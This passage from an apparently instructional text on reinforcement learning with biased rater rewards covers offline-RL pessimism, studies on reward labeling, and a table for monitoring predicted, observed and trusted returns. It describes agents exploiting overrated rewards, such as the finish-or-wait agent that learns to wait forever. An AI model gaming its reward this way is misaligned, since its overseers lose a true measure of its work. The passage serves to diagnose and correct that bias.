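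This requires both a pessimistic method and recordings that favour good behaviour. Offline methods are pessimistic in that they assign low values to actions whose consequences the recordings don't show. When the hopping robot falls, its recording ends, so the longest recordings are mostly of robots that hop well. An agent that tries to stay within the recorded situations for as long as possible therefore learns to hop. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. On the tasks where falls end the episode, they removed the final transitions when training on wrong rewards, because an agent with negated rewards might otherwise have learned that falling ends its losses.

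The same effect could protect the finish-or-wait agent. If every recorded episode finishes at once, a sufficiently pessimistic method gives waiting a low value whatever the raters say about finishing. But if the recordings also contain many long waits, pessimism no longer rules out waiting, and a bias of 1.2 leads the agent to wait.

Li and colleagues found the same limits in their experiments. On HalfCheetah, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. They generally did worse than agents trained on true rewards when the recordings came from a mixture of good and bad policies. CQL, an offline form of Q-learning that lowers the values of actions the recordings don't support, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on every set of recordings from a walking robot. Ordinary online DQN doesn't lower values in this way, and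 it collects its own data, so it can find and exploit whatever its raters overrate.

Later studies fit this explanation. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reversed a growing share of the reward labels for an offline glucose controller. Performance worsened significantly only when all the labels were wrong, probably because the recorded treatment already aimed at good control. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found that simple labels were enough in easy driving scenes, but better labels mattered when objects hid pedestrians. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) shows that a designer should concentrate scarce labels on the states the best policy would visit. Its selection method, SURE, estimates which states those are and reached strong performance with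 fewer labels than competing methods.

Li and colleagues suggest checking an offline result by training again on zero, random and negated rewards. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of these agents still reaches 80, the recorded data account for most of the performance, so a good result with the raters' scores is weak evidence that the scores are right.

### How to monitor training

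A designer can diagnose most of these problems by tracking three quantities at regular intervals:

- **The predicted return** is the network's value for the actions the agent takes.
- **The observed return** is the discounted sum of the raters' scores that follow.
- **The trusted return** is the same sum using scores from the more reliable method behind the trusted check set.

To compare predicted values with observed returns, Nagarajan and colleagues run the agent for 125,000 steps with almost no exploration after every 250,000 training steps. For every state and action in the completed episodes, they calculate the predicted value minus the discounted return that followed, then average these differences. The observed rewards must be clipped as they were in training, or the predictions and returns will be on different scales. The trusted scores should stay unclipped because they are used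 partly to detect harm from clipping.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return stays well above observed return | Overestimation | Lower the learning rate, use Double DQN or Deep Double Q-learning, or reduce γ if late rewards matter little |
| Predicted return stays well below observed return | Huber loss with skewed noise, or too strong a correction for overestimation | Average more raters before computing the loss, try squared error, or weaken the correction |
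| Observed return rises while trusted return falls | Reward bias | Stop training and correct the scores |
| Observed return falls while trusted return rises | Raters undervalue the new behaviour or have become stricter | Have the same raters score old and new behaviour in random order |
| Observed and trusted returns both fluctuate without improving | Too much noise or too little exploration | Average more raters, try a learned reward estimate, or explore more |

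The predicted and observed returns can agree even when the rewards are biased. For the finish-or-wait agent that has learned to wait forever, both are 12, but the trusted return is 0.

That agent also never completes an episode, so a program that averages only completed episodes would leave out its failure. The designer should therefore track how many episodes reach the time limit. For those episodes, Nagarajan and colleagues add the network's own value for the last state in place of the missing rewards. This is harmless if the episode is long enough. But if the limit is ten steps and γ is 0.9, the added value still has a weight of 35% in the return from the first step. A network that predicts 20 for both the first and last states, when the correct observed return from each is 12, would appear to be only 5.2 too high instead of 8.

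Trusted scores are expensive, so a designer has to judge trends from a small sample. If trusted returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 5, the average of 25 episodes has a standard error of 1, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4. A fall of about 3, roughly two standard errors, is worth investigating. Using the same starting states at each check usually makes the comparison more precise.

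If reward bias has caused the trusted return to fall, the designer should restore the last network saved before the fall and find which behaviour became more common. The designer should then use trusted scores for a sample of that behaviour to estimate the correction to the reward.

The program should also correct the rewards already in the replay memory before training resumes. A memory of a million transitions keeps some old scores until a million new steps have replaced them. If the old scores overrate waiting by 1.2 and the new ones are correct, the average bias for waiting stays above 1 until new scores make up a sixth of the stored transitions in which the agent waited. The program can make this correction only if it has kept the individual ratings or can identify the affected transitions.
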